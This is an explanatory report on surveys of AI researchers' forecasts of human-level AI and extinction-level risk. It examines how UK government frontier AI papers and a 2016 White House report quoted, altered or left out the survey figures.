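# Surveys of AI Researchers as Evidence in Legislatures and Government Reports

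## What do the surveys ask, and what do their figures mean?

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers collect estimates from people who publish in the field, mostly on when machines will match human abilities and how likely advanced AI is to end in disaster. Neither event has happened, so there are no past cases to count, and researchers' judgement is one of the few sources of numbers on the subject. Since 2016 the largest such surveys have come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, and its co-authors. Witnesses, legislators and officials have quoted some of the results in hearings, debates and government papers. To judge whether they quoted them well, a reader needs to know what questions the researchers answered, which were more complicated than a phrase like "a 5% chance of extinction" suggests.

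### Who answered

Five surveys supply most of the figures, and the oldest differs from the other four. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported answers gathered in 2012 and 2013 from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on "artificial general intelligence" (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 100 of the most-cited authors in the field. The response rate was 65% at the general-intelligence conferences and 10% in the Greek association. As a result, 115 of the 170 answers came from people who had attended events that one or both authors organised or hosted, and only 29 came from the most-cited authors. On average, the general-intelligence group gave a 24% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome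 and the most-cited authors gave 8%, so the pooled figure of 18% depends a good deal on who responded.

Later surveys used a cleaner rule, inviting everyone, or a random half of everyone, who had recently published at a leading venue. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) began the series now called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, inviting authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed authors from the 2018 meetings of the same conferences, with a partly reworded questionnaire. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all of the 2016 questions. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts expanded the invitation to six venues and offered each participant $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues,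 October 2025) is the journal account of that round and the source of the 2023 results below, unless another source is named.

| Survey | When people answered | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | November 2012 to mid-2013 | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| Expert Survey, 2016 | May–June 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019, part in March 2020 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
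| Expert Survey, 2022 | June–August 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| Expert Survey, 2023 | October 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% |

The 15% for 2023 leaves out 1,607 emails that bounced or failed. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents results from a 2024 round, so the 2023 figures are no longer the newest.

The totals in the "answered" column overstate how many responses any single figure is based on. Of the 524 people who replied to Zhang and colleagues, 214 skipped the forecasting questions and a few more gave unusable answers, which left 296 for the forecasts. In the Expert Surveys, the organisers deliberately send most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents, so that they can ask more questions without making the survey longer, as AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Grace in 2025, explains. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who reached a question answered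 it. A small number of responses to a question in these surveys therefore doesn't mean that many people refused to answer, but it is still the number to cite.

### Two definitions and two sets of dates

The timing question officials are most likely to encounter is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The Expert Surveys define HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to exclude tasks that inherently require a human, such as serving on a jury, and consider only whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them. They also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

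A second question concerned full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. The answers to the two questions were decades apart, although the events they describe sound nearly the same.

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
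| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap of almost 70 years between the resulting dates. Some of it may be a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is asked. The FAOL group also had to forecast the automation of four particular jobs first, including truck driver and AI researcher, and was not told to assume undisturbed science. A sentence such as "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" gives only the earlier of the two dates. Someone who wanted to reassure a committee could cite 2116 from the same paper with equal justification.

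The 50% date is also a more processed number than it looks. Each respondent supplied three points, for example a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. The analysts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through each person's three points, which gives a probability *F*ᵢ(*t*) that person *i* assigns to HLMI arriving by year *t*. They then averaged the curves across all *n* people:

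*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)]

The published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 0.5. So "2047" means that respondents, on average, assigned a 50% probability to HLMI by that year. The share of respondents who expected HLMI by 2047 may also be close to half, but the date doesn't measure that share.

Other ways of summarising the answers give different years. For the 2016 survey, the averaged curve gives 2061. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the same answers by taking the median of the curves' parameters, and AI Impacts reported 2057 as the median answer among people who named a year for a 50% chance. Differences this small hardly matter for policy, but they mean that two officials can correctly cite different dates from the same survey.

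Comparisons across surveys are riskier, because the surveys define the milestone differently. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", which is much easier than beating every worker at every task on both quality and price. Their overall median for a 50% chance was 2040. Zhang and colleagues used a standard between these two, machines that collectively outdo the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and their 50% year was 2060. Across the surveys, the dates go from 2040 to around 2060, stay there for three surveys, and then drop to 2047, and the first change is partly due to the change of definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes Müller and Bostrom, the 2016 survey and the 2023 survey as "a consistent shift toward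 earlier estimates", which these dates do not support.

### The risk questions of 2023

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two questions that mentioned human extinction. In the first, more general question, respondents had to suppose that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second was one of three more direct questions, assigned at random, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which this report calls an extinction-level outcome.

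| Question | What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | The long-run impact being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", supposing HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances | "Future AI advances causing" an extinction-level outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Control | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" an extinction-level outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
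| 100 years | As in the AI advances question, but "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Short quotations tend to lose the differences in wording between the questions. Only the general question is premised on HLMI being built, so its 5% is a conditional probability. Someone who thinks HLMI unlikely could answer 20% and still think the overall danger small. Only the 100-year question has a deadline. The general question gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome and leaves respondents to imagine others, while the direct questions combine extinction and disempowerment. The *FAQ* concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other kinds of catastrophe, which is some evidence that the share is low, and AI Impacts warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

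The control question in the table describes a narrower event than the AI advances question, since losing control is only one way in which AI could cause a catastrophe. Its probability should therefore be the same or lower, yet its median was higher in both 2022 and 2023. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggested that the cause was either chance or people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a vague one. Chance became a weaker explanation when the same order appeared in 2023 with several times as many answers. A speaker can double the headline figure, from 5% to 10%, by choosing the control question.

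Reporting the mean instead of the median raises the figure further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean answer to the AI advances question was 16.2%, more than three times the median. A minority of very high answers raises the mean but not the median. Müller and Bostrom published means for their impact question, so their 18% for "extremely bad" should be compared with the Expert Survey's means for the general question, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, not with its medians of 5%. Their abstract also mentions a chance of "about one in three" that things turn out badly. That figure adds the 18% to another 13% for outcomes "on balance bad", so it is not an estimate of catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues reported a median of 2% for "extremely bad" from 373 people, lower than the Expert Survey's medians.

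People who quote the 2023 survey give less space to its optimistic results. On the general question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This makes it hard to sort the respondents into the worried and the unworried.

Extinction was also a small part of the questionnaire. Grace and colleagues asked about the feasibility of 39 tasks, and asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these respondents, 86% said false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. The share was 73% both for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. On a question closer to policy, 70% wanted society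 to give AI safety research more priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016. Each of these figures is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, which is much easier to quote correctly than a median probability.

### What a median allows one to say

Suppose five people estimate a risk at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean is 17.2%. Two of the five, or 40%, gave at least 10%, and one thinks the event is more likely than not. These figures all describe the same five answers, but a sentence that confuses one with another will be false even if every number in it is correct.

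In the 2022 Expert Survey, for example, 559 people answered the general question, and their median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. AI Impacts adds that 48% of respondents gave at least 10%, and that 25% gave zero. Only 162 people answered the control question, and their median was 10%. Four sentences that someone might write from these results differ considerably in accuracy.

"Researchers put the risk at 5%" is acceptable shorthand for the median answer to the general question, but a poor description of what researchers think. A quarter of respondents said zero and 48% said 10% or more. That leaves 27% for every answer in between, so at most about one respondent in four can have answered 5%. The sentence suggests a settled professional estimate, when the answers varied widely. It also needs to name the question, because the median answer to the control question was 10%.

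The claim that "half of researchers give 10%" is missing the words "at least". With them, it is accurate for the control question, where a median of 10% means that half or more of the 162 people answered 10% or higher. For the general question, the accurate version is "nearly half gave at least 10%". Without "at least", the sentence presents a minimum as an estimate, and listeners will picture a large group of researchers who all gave the same number.

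The claim that "a majority give at least 10%" is false for the general question, where the share was 48%. For the control question, the median doesn't quite establish it. With 162 answers, the median is the midpoint between the 81st and 82nd in order of size, so if those were 8% and 12%, the median would be 10% but exactly half of the respondents would have given 10% or more. In the 2023 survey, 51% of the 661 people who answered the control question did give at least 10%. Even if they were a perfect random sample, the sampling error would be about four percentage points either way, so this result cannot show that most researchers in the field hold the view. Speakers who want a majority can cite a firmer one at a lower threshold, since 58% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

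The last sentence, "5% of researchers expect extinction", is wrong on any of the questions. It mistakes the probability that the median respondent assigned for the share of respondents who expect extinction. This understates how many people saw a substantial risk, and it also implies that some of them made a firm prediction when they did not. A median cannot show how many respondents think catastrophe is more likely than not.

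The medians for the five outcomes on the general question can also mislead. In 2022 they were 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, from best to worst, which add up to 60%. Each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%, so no respondent can have given all five medians, and a chart of them does not show anybody's opinion. The means do add up to 100%, give or take rounding.

Even the journal paper words one of these figures inconsistently. In the abstract, Grace and colleagues write that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Where they report the three direct questions, they give the same percentages for respondents who chose "greater than 10%", and a chart in the appendix uses "10% or higher". The difference matters because people like round numbers, so many respondents may have answered exactly 10%. The control question had 661 answers and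 a median of 10%, so the 331st answer, ranked by size, was 10%, and at most 330 people, or 49.9%, can have answered above it. The reported 51% must therefore include people who answered exactly 10%. "At least" is correct, and it matches the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), whose abstract gives the range as 37.8% to 51.4%. An official who copied "greater than" from the journal would have made a small mistake in good faith.

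### What a faithful citation keeps

A faithful citation of one of these surveys includes the question, the population, the number of answers, the date and the main caveat.

The meaning of a survey figure depends on the question asked. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens with the claim that the leading AI scientists see a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. But 5% was the median answer to the survey's other questions, and the median for the question about losing control of AI was 10%. The claim also leaves out disempowerment, which the survey question included alongside extinction.

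It is accurate to call the respondents "published AI researchers", but not "the leading AI scientists". The people invited in 2023 had published at one of six well-regarded venues in the previous year. That is a real qualification, but the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years.

The relevant sample size is the number of people who answered the question quoted. "2,778 researchers gave a median of 10%" overstates that number by more than 2,000, because 661 people answered the control question. The 2022 version of the question had 162 answers, so a share near one half has a sampling error of about eight percentage points in each direction.

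The date of a survey matters even though the median has held steady. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The 2023 results were public by January 2024, so a speaker who quoted the 48% after that was using a superseded and more alarming figure. Opinion on other matters may have moved the opposite way. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ, so the two shares do not measure a trend, but a legislator who hears one of them without a year could not tell which survey it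 came from.

The main caveat depends on the figure. For an HLMI date, it is that the question about occupations produced a date almost 70 years later. For a risk figure, it is that the answers are guesses and shift with the wording. The organisers have been open about this. AI Impacts told participants in its 2022 questionnaire that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for their "current best guesses", and Grace and colleagues write that such predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". Response bias, the error that arises when those who answer think differently from those who don't, is another reason to give the response rate where there is room.

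Some citations meet most of this standard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study of the audience at a Harvard event, borrowed the AI advances question. For comparison, it gives the original wording and year, identifies the respondents as AI researchers, reports the number of answers (1,321), the median and the mean, and notes that the survey had several differently framed versions. A witness before a committee has less room than an academic paper, but could say something similar in about twenty seconds: "In October 2023, 661 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that our inability to control advanced AI leads to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. These were guesses, and similar questions drew medians of 5%."

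## What did the British government's 2023 frontier AI papers take from the surveys?

The British government drew on researcher surveys in two papers it published in October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Officials used the surveys' forecasts of when machines might match people. They left out every estimate of extinction risk, although all three surveys behind their main forecast had asked about it.

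### Who wrote and reviewed the papers

The main paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), came from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which credited no individual authors. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, Arvind Narayanan and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning. DSIT states that the paper represents neither the experts' views nor government policy. The web edition, *Frontier AI*, has the same wording on surveys.

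The UK Government Office for Science wrote the second paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. Its staff spent April to September 2023 reading the literature and consulting more than 50 experts. The staff thank Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and many British academics. The words "Not a statement of government policy" appear under the title.

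Neither paper therefore represents the government's position, but ministers gave them some official weight. In the UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan called Britain the first country "to formally summarise the risks" of AI. The release also announced a third paper, on generative AI up to 2025, which drew partly on intelligence assessments and contains no survey figure.

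### A 10% chance by 2035

One sentence in the discussion paper depends directly on the surveys. DSIT writes that, in some surveys of people who publish on machine learning, "the median respondent predicts a greater than 10% chance" that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2035. It adds that critics have challenged these surveys.

Two of the three surveys that DSIT cites roughly support this. The aggregate forecast put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2025 in the 2016 Expert Survey and by 2029 in the 2022 survey. Both forecasts passed 10% well before 2035, so DSIT could have chosen an earlier, more striking date.

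*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* averaged all respondents' probabilities, so neither of those dates describes the median respondent. An average can pass 10% while the median is far below it. If two researchers out of ten give a 60% chance by 2035 and the other eight give 2%, the average is 13.6% and the median is 2%. This problem especially affects early dates, because a minority who expect HLMI soon can supply most of the early probability.

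The third survey is closer to DSIT's wording because Zhang and colleagues combined answers using medians, but their main text gives a 50% year and no 10% year. When they tried both methods on their data, the 50% year hardly changed, but the median method produced a steeper curve. A steeper curve with the same midpoint puts less probability in the early years, so the choice of method matters more for a claim about a 10% chance than for the usual claim about a 50% chance.

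DSIT also changed the milestone, because its sentence appears in a passage about AI agents that "can perform most economically valuable tasks better than human experts". HLMI covers every task, so it is mostly harder to achieve. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance should give DSIT's milestone roughly the same chance or a higher one, so the change probably doesn't exaggerate the finding.

A more serious omission is the same surveys' other timing question, about the full automation of labour. The aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of this by 2036 in the 2016 survey and by 2050 in the 2022 survey. DSIT's sentence would have been wrong on that question, by one year using the 2016 survey and by fifteen years using the 2022 survey.

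The sentence also leaves out how much the answers varied. In 2016, the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years among respondents with first degrees from Asia, and within 74 years among those with first degrees from North America. Wording also affected the answers. In the 2019 survey, people asked to name a year for a given probability gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked to name a probability for a given year. DSIT's "greater than 10%" is loose enough to remain true across much of this variation, which is a point in its favour. A more accurate version would have been "in two surveys, researchers' average forecast gave more than a 10% chance by 2035, but a similar question about jobs produced later dates".

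### The three numbers in footnote 100

DSIT put most of its caveats in footnote 100, which lists the three surveys with their numbers of respondents, response rates and a note on bias. Most people who quote the surveys provide less than this. However, the numbers of respondents do not all measure the same thing.

| Survey | Respondents, according to DSIT | What the number counts | Total who answered | Response rate: DSIT / survey |
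|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Survey, 2016 | 406 | People in a check on who had responded | 352 | 20% / 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 296 | Responses usable for the forecasts | 524 | 20% / 20% |
| Expert Survey, 2022 | 734 | Apparently everyone who answered | 738 | 17% / 17% |

The figure of 406 comes from an appendix to the 2016 paper, where the researchers compared the demographics of respondents with those of 399 people who had not replied. They do not explain why this group of respondents is larger than the 352 they report for the survey. DSIT's figure also conflicts with the response rate it gives, because 406 responses to 1,634 invitations would be 25%.

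For the 2019 survey, DSIT chose the more informative number of respondents, 296, which counts the people whose forecasts Zhang and colleagues could use. Of these, 289 gave an HLMI forecast. But the 20% response rate beside the 296 is based on all 524 people who replied. The 296 were only 11% of those invited, so a reader who pairs the two figures will overestimate participation in the forecasts. For the 2022 survey, DSIT's count differs by four from the 738 given in the later journal paper on the 2023 survey, too little to affect the 17% response rate.

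None of these slips changes DSIT's argument, but they show how easily a writer can lose track of what a respondent count refers to when copying it from a paper that gives several.

DSIT writes that researchers checked the first two surveys for response bias and found no significant evidence of it, though unmeasured variables might still matter. This is a fair summary of their conclusions, but it leaves out that, in the data from both surveys, better-established researchers were less likely to respond. Respondents to the 2016 survey averaged about 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for nonrespondents. Both differences are statistically significant. In 2019, respondents had lower scores on the h-index, a measure of output and citations, and were more likely to work in universities.

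This probably doesn't weaken the 2035 sentence much, because the 2016 team found that neither citations nor seniority predicted a person's HLMI forecast. They report no such check for the question about extremely bad outcomes. Comparing careers also can't show whether people with strong views on AI were more willing to take part, which is the bias that critics worry about most.

DSIT is inconsistent about which surveys the criticism applies to. The main text says "these surveys have been critiqued", which implies all three, but the footnote applies the remark only to the 2022 survey and gives its 17% response rate as one of the objections. That is not very different from 20%, so anyone who finds it disqualifying should also doubt the other two. The PDF links to the critique, a 2023 blog post by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell about whether half of AI researchers see a 10% chance that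 AI will kill everyone. DSIT used a post about the extinction figure to qualify a forecast of dates, and never told readers what the extinction figure was.

DSIT dates the three surveys by their publication years, 2018, 2022 and 2022, but people answered them in 2016, 2019 and the summer of 2022. All the answers predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although DSIT's paper is largely about systems of that kind. DSIT could not have used anything newer, since the 2023 Expert Survey was still collecting answers in October 2023, but it could have given the years in which people responded.

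### Had the researchers' forecasts been any good?

DSIT also uses the 2016 survey in the discussion paper as a set of predictions to check against events. It writes that recent progress "has greatly surpassed expert predictions in many domains, while underperforming in other areas", and cites a 2023 scoring of the 2016 forecasts and an essay on how language models had surprised people.

An earlier tally by Zhang and colleagues was less dramatic. The 2016 forecasts implied that about 3.9 of the survey's milestones would happen by January 2022, and two did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both happened earlier than forecast. A program beat top poker players about two years before the respondents' 50% date, and another beat the human benchmark on Atari games more than thirteen years before the 50% date for that milestone. The tally ended before the advances that DSIT had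 most in mind, so it is compatible with DSIT's account. But if researchers misjudged specific milestones by that much, their date for a far vaguer one deserves little weight, which is how DSIT treated it. DSIT considered the surveys alongside the stated ambitions of OpenAI and DeepMind and forecasts based on trends in computing costs, and concluded only that advanced general-purpose agents "might be developed in the future".

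### "Many, if not most" researchers

Two sentences after the 2035 forecast, however, DSIT writes that "many, if not most, other researchers" do not expect AI to equal people across the board within twenty years, and "do not agree that it is a concern." This is a stronger kind of claim than the one about 2035, because "most" describes a share of the field.

DSIT supports this claim in footnote 102 with two sources. One is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with written and spoken language. DSIT doesn't give a question, the number of respondents or a result from the survey, so a reader cannot tell whether it supports the part about dates, the part about concern, or both. The link in the PDF doesn't clarify this, because it highlights a passage on the survey's web page that ends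 with the words "inductive bias, and interdisciplinary science". Inductive bias means the assumptions built into a learning system, so those words concern how to do research, not when AI will match people.

The other source is a *Scientific American* article by Gary Marcus, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think". An article by one sceptic is poor evidence of how many researchers share his view. Even if the language-processing survey had found exactly what DSIT claims, it would have covered only one branch of the field.

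The surveys in footnote 100 would have been better evidence for the first half of the claim. Among people in the 2016 survey who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the median was 2057, 14 years after DSIT's twenty-year period ends in 2043. The 2016 paper also mentions a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh with an almost identical question, in which the median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", DSIT was probably right that most researchers did not expect such systems within twenty years.

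The second half is less well supported. The 2016 survey showed respondents part of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Eleven per cent said it was not a real problem, and 19% said it was not an important one. The remaining 70% thought it was at least moderately important, although only 5% placed it among the most important problems in the field. When asked about priorities, 48% wanted society to do more to minimise the risks of AI, and 12% wanted it to do less.

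DSIT's claim has some support in the same survey, where 63% of respondents thought that working on Russell's problem at that time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. This fits better with the view that the problem is real but can wait, though it could be summarised as a lack of concern. On these figures, DSIT could defensibly have written that "many researchers do not see it as a concern", but not "most".

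The surveys show one group of people with divided expectations. The same researcher can give a 10% chance of arrival by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060, and worry about the result. By writing "other researchers", DSIT also implies that those who see a real chance of early arrival and those who think it unlikely are different people.

For the claim that might alarm readers, DSIT gave numbers of respondents, response rates and a check for bias, and cited a critic, but it gave only two titles for the reassuring claim, which says more about the field as a whole. A minister who read only the main text could not tell that the reassuring claim had weaker support.

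### How the Government Office for Science handled the dates

Annex A is more sceptical of forecasts in general. Paragraph 20 calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that must make assumptions about the future, can draw on too narrow a pool of expertise, and may leave out relevant factors such as combinations of several AI systems, regulation and public acceptance. According to the paper, forecasts work better alongside qualitative judgement.

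In paragraph 21, the paper traces surveys back to the early 1970s. It warns that they use different questions and definitions, "making direct comparisons challenging", and can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias. The opening sentence cites six surveys under seven reference numbers, because one by Gruetzemacher appears twice. The six include Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2016 and 2022 Expert Surveys, but not Zhang and colleagues' survey. The only source for the warning about quality is Mitchell's blog post. The warning is reasonable, and the survey papers concede parts of it, but the paragraph does not specify which survey has which fault. Müller and Bostrom's small survey, for example, has different weaknesses from the Expert Surveys.

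Twelve paragraphs later, the paper makes the comparison it had warned against. It says that surveys from 2011 to 2022 give a 50% likelihood of "human level AI by 2040-2068", and cites no source for either end of the range. The earlier date matches Müller and Bostrom's median, but the later one doesn't match the headline results of the 2016, 2019 and 2022 surveys, which all fall between 2057 and 2061. The range also combines surveys that defined the milestone differently, and leaves out full automation of labour, which would have extended it by almost a century.

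The paper does mention "significant inter-subject variation", and the rest of that paragraph discourages readers from relying on the dates. It reports that its own experts' estimates for the first artificial general intelligence ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. A note explains that this "does not reflect a large survey" and makes no claim to a representative sample. Just before this, the paper warns that many of the experts who predict early arrival have a commercial interest in it, and that companies have reasons to keep investors excited. That warning is useful because the consultation included staff from several AI companies. Neither paper applies it to the surveys, though 21% of respondents to the 2016 survey worked in industry.

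The Government Office for Science built the five scenarios for 2030 in Annex A from workshops and other contributions by more than 30 experts, using a method for combining uncertain factors in plausible ways. The scenarios do not depend on dates from the surveys. In one, a company launches a system that it calls artificial general intelligence. In another, investors are disappointed by AI. The Office attaches no probability to either and states that scenarios "are not predictions". According to the publication page of the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), officials added the separate *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* as Annex C in April 2025, eighteen months after the summit.

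### How unlikely is "highly unlikely"?

Annex A defines existential risk as human extinction or societal collapse and describes its likelihood in words, whereas the surveys use numbers. Its summary states that there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, and that "many experts see this as highly unlikely." Annex A ends with a chart that gives such phrases numerical values, the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the British official responsible for standards in intelligence analysis. Without the chart, a reader would take "highly unlikely" to mean a very small chance.

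| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

On this scale, "highly unlikely" means a 10% to 20% chance. If the summary uses the term this way, the reassuring experts in the government's paper put the risk of extinction or collapse at 10% or more. That is at least twice the median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. A 5% chance would count as a "remote chance" on the same scale.

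This was probably not intended. Paragraph 87, which discusses the subject at length, says that many experts see a risk "with very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised". "Very low likelihood" is not a phrase on the yardstick, and it fits the lowest band better than it fits 10–20%. The sentence also reports the views of experts who may never have seen the scale. However, the paper uses yardstick terms elsewhere for its own judgements, for example in saying it is "almost certain" that frontier models will become more capable. The paper does not state which uses of these phrases follow the scale.

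The ambiguity matters because the two readings lead to different policies. A 10% chance of societal collapse would reassure few governments. A survey figure, with its caveats, would have been easier to interpret than an ambiguous phrase.

### Names in place of percentages

Neither paper includes a survey's percentage for human extinction. The closest is the phrase "10% chance" in the title of Mitchell's post, which is listed in the references to Annex A. The post seems to be listed a second time as evidence of the "loud and contentious debate" over existential risk, but by that point the web page's reference list is one number behind the text, so the note leads to the wrong entry.

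DSIT used these surveys for dates but not for risks, and gives no reason. Each of the three surveys in its footnote 100 gave a median probability for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, 2% in one and 5% in the other two. The 2022 survey also had a median of 10%, from only 162 people, on human inability to control advanced AI, which is the subject of one of DSIT's three headings on risk. The small number of answers and Mitchell's criticism would have been reasonable grounds for caution, but DSIT had accepted similar weaknesses in the forecast for 2035.

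In the discussion paper's section on loss of control, DSIT writes that "many experts" think the likelihood is very low, citing an opinion article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, and that many others see loss of control as "a real possibility" that could be permanent and catastrophic. As evidence for the second view, DSIT names Hinton and Bengio in footnote 249, describing them as the two most highly cited computer scientists of all time, and quotes the 2023 public statement on extinction risk. The heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and over 100 AI professors signed that statement.

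Famous names show that the concern is not a fringe one, but a list of signatories cannot show how many researchers declined to sign or never saw the statement, and it gives no probability. The names are also not fully independent of the papers, since Bengio sat on the panel that reviewed the DSIT paper and Hinton is among the experts thanked in Annex A. The surveys have serious faults, but they count the people who disagree and quantify the disagreement, whereas DSIT's "very low" could mean 2% or one in a million.

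## Which survey figures have reached the US Congress and US government reports?

In October 2016 the White House quoted a survey of researchers in a report on AI policy and gave the survey's main forecast date correctly. Nobody quoted a survey of AI researchers aloud at two prominent Senate hearings in May and July 2023, although the results of the 2022 Expert Survey were public by then. Witnesses at the July hearing told senators what "many" researchers believed without giving a number or a source.

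### The White House and the year 2040

A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, cited Müller and Bostrom's survey in its 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The citation appears in a passage on how the government might keep track of AI. According to the report, 80% of respondents expected "human-level General AI" eventually, half thought it "at least 50 percent likely" by 2040, and most expected it to go on to surpass human intelligence.

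NSTC worded the 2040 figure accurately, keeping the "at least" that a median requires, but it calls the respondents "AI researchers" and doesn't give the sample size, the response rate or the date they answered. Only 170 people replied, most of them participants in events linked to the survey's authors. A footnote dates the survey to 2014, but the respondents had answered three or four years before the White House quoted them.

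NSTC also changed the milestone. It defines General AI as a system at least as capable as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks", while Müller and Bostrom had asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human. Such a machine might still be worse than people at many cognitive tasks, so NSTC applied the 2040 date to a harder milestone than the one respondents were asked about.

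In the report, NSTC calls the survey's predictions "highly uncertain" and cites two reviews in a footnote. One, by Carrie Mullins, found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead "were rarely better than coin-flips". The other covered 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012 and found that most were for General AI within the next 20 years. Both are good reasons to distrust a date 24 years away, but they apply to experts in general. A reader would not learn from them that the group surveyed was small and oddly chosen.

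Sixteen pages earlier, NSTC describes expert opinion differently. It reports, and agrees with, a "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". A footnote gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to "centuries from now", with no source for either end. A consensus on "at least decades" is hard to reconcile with a range that starts 14 years away, or with a survey in which half the respondents saw even odds or better within 24 years. NSTC may have meant that private-sector experts disagreed with the people Müller and Bostrom had asked, but it gives no count of private-sector opinion, and the survey result is the only one of these claims that a reader could check.

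NSTC left out the survey's results on risk, as British officials did with later surveys in 2023. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an average probability of 18% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. NSTC's report does discuss people losing control of superintelligent machines and ending up "extinct at worst", but it calls this a "dystopian vision" and associates it with science fiction and "some influential industry leaders". It contrasts this with a more positive view "held by many researchers". Some researchers shared the worry, according to the survey that the report cites fifteen pages later.

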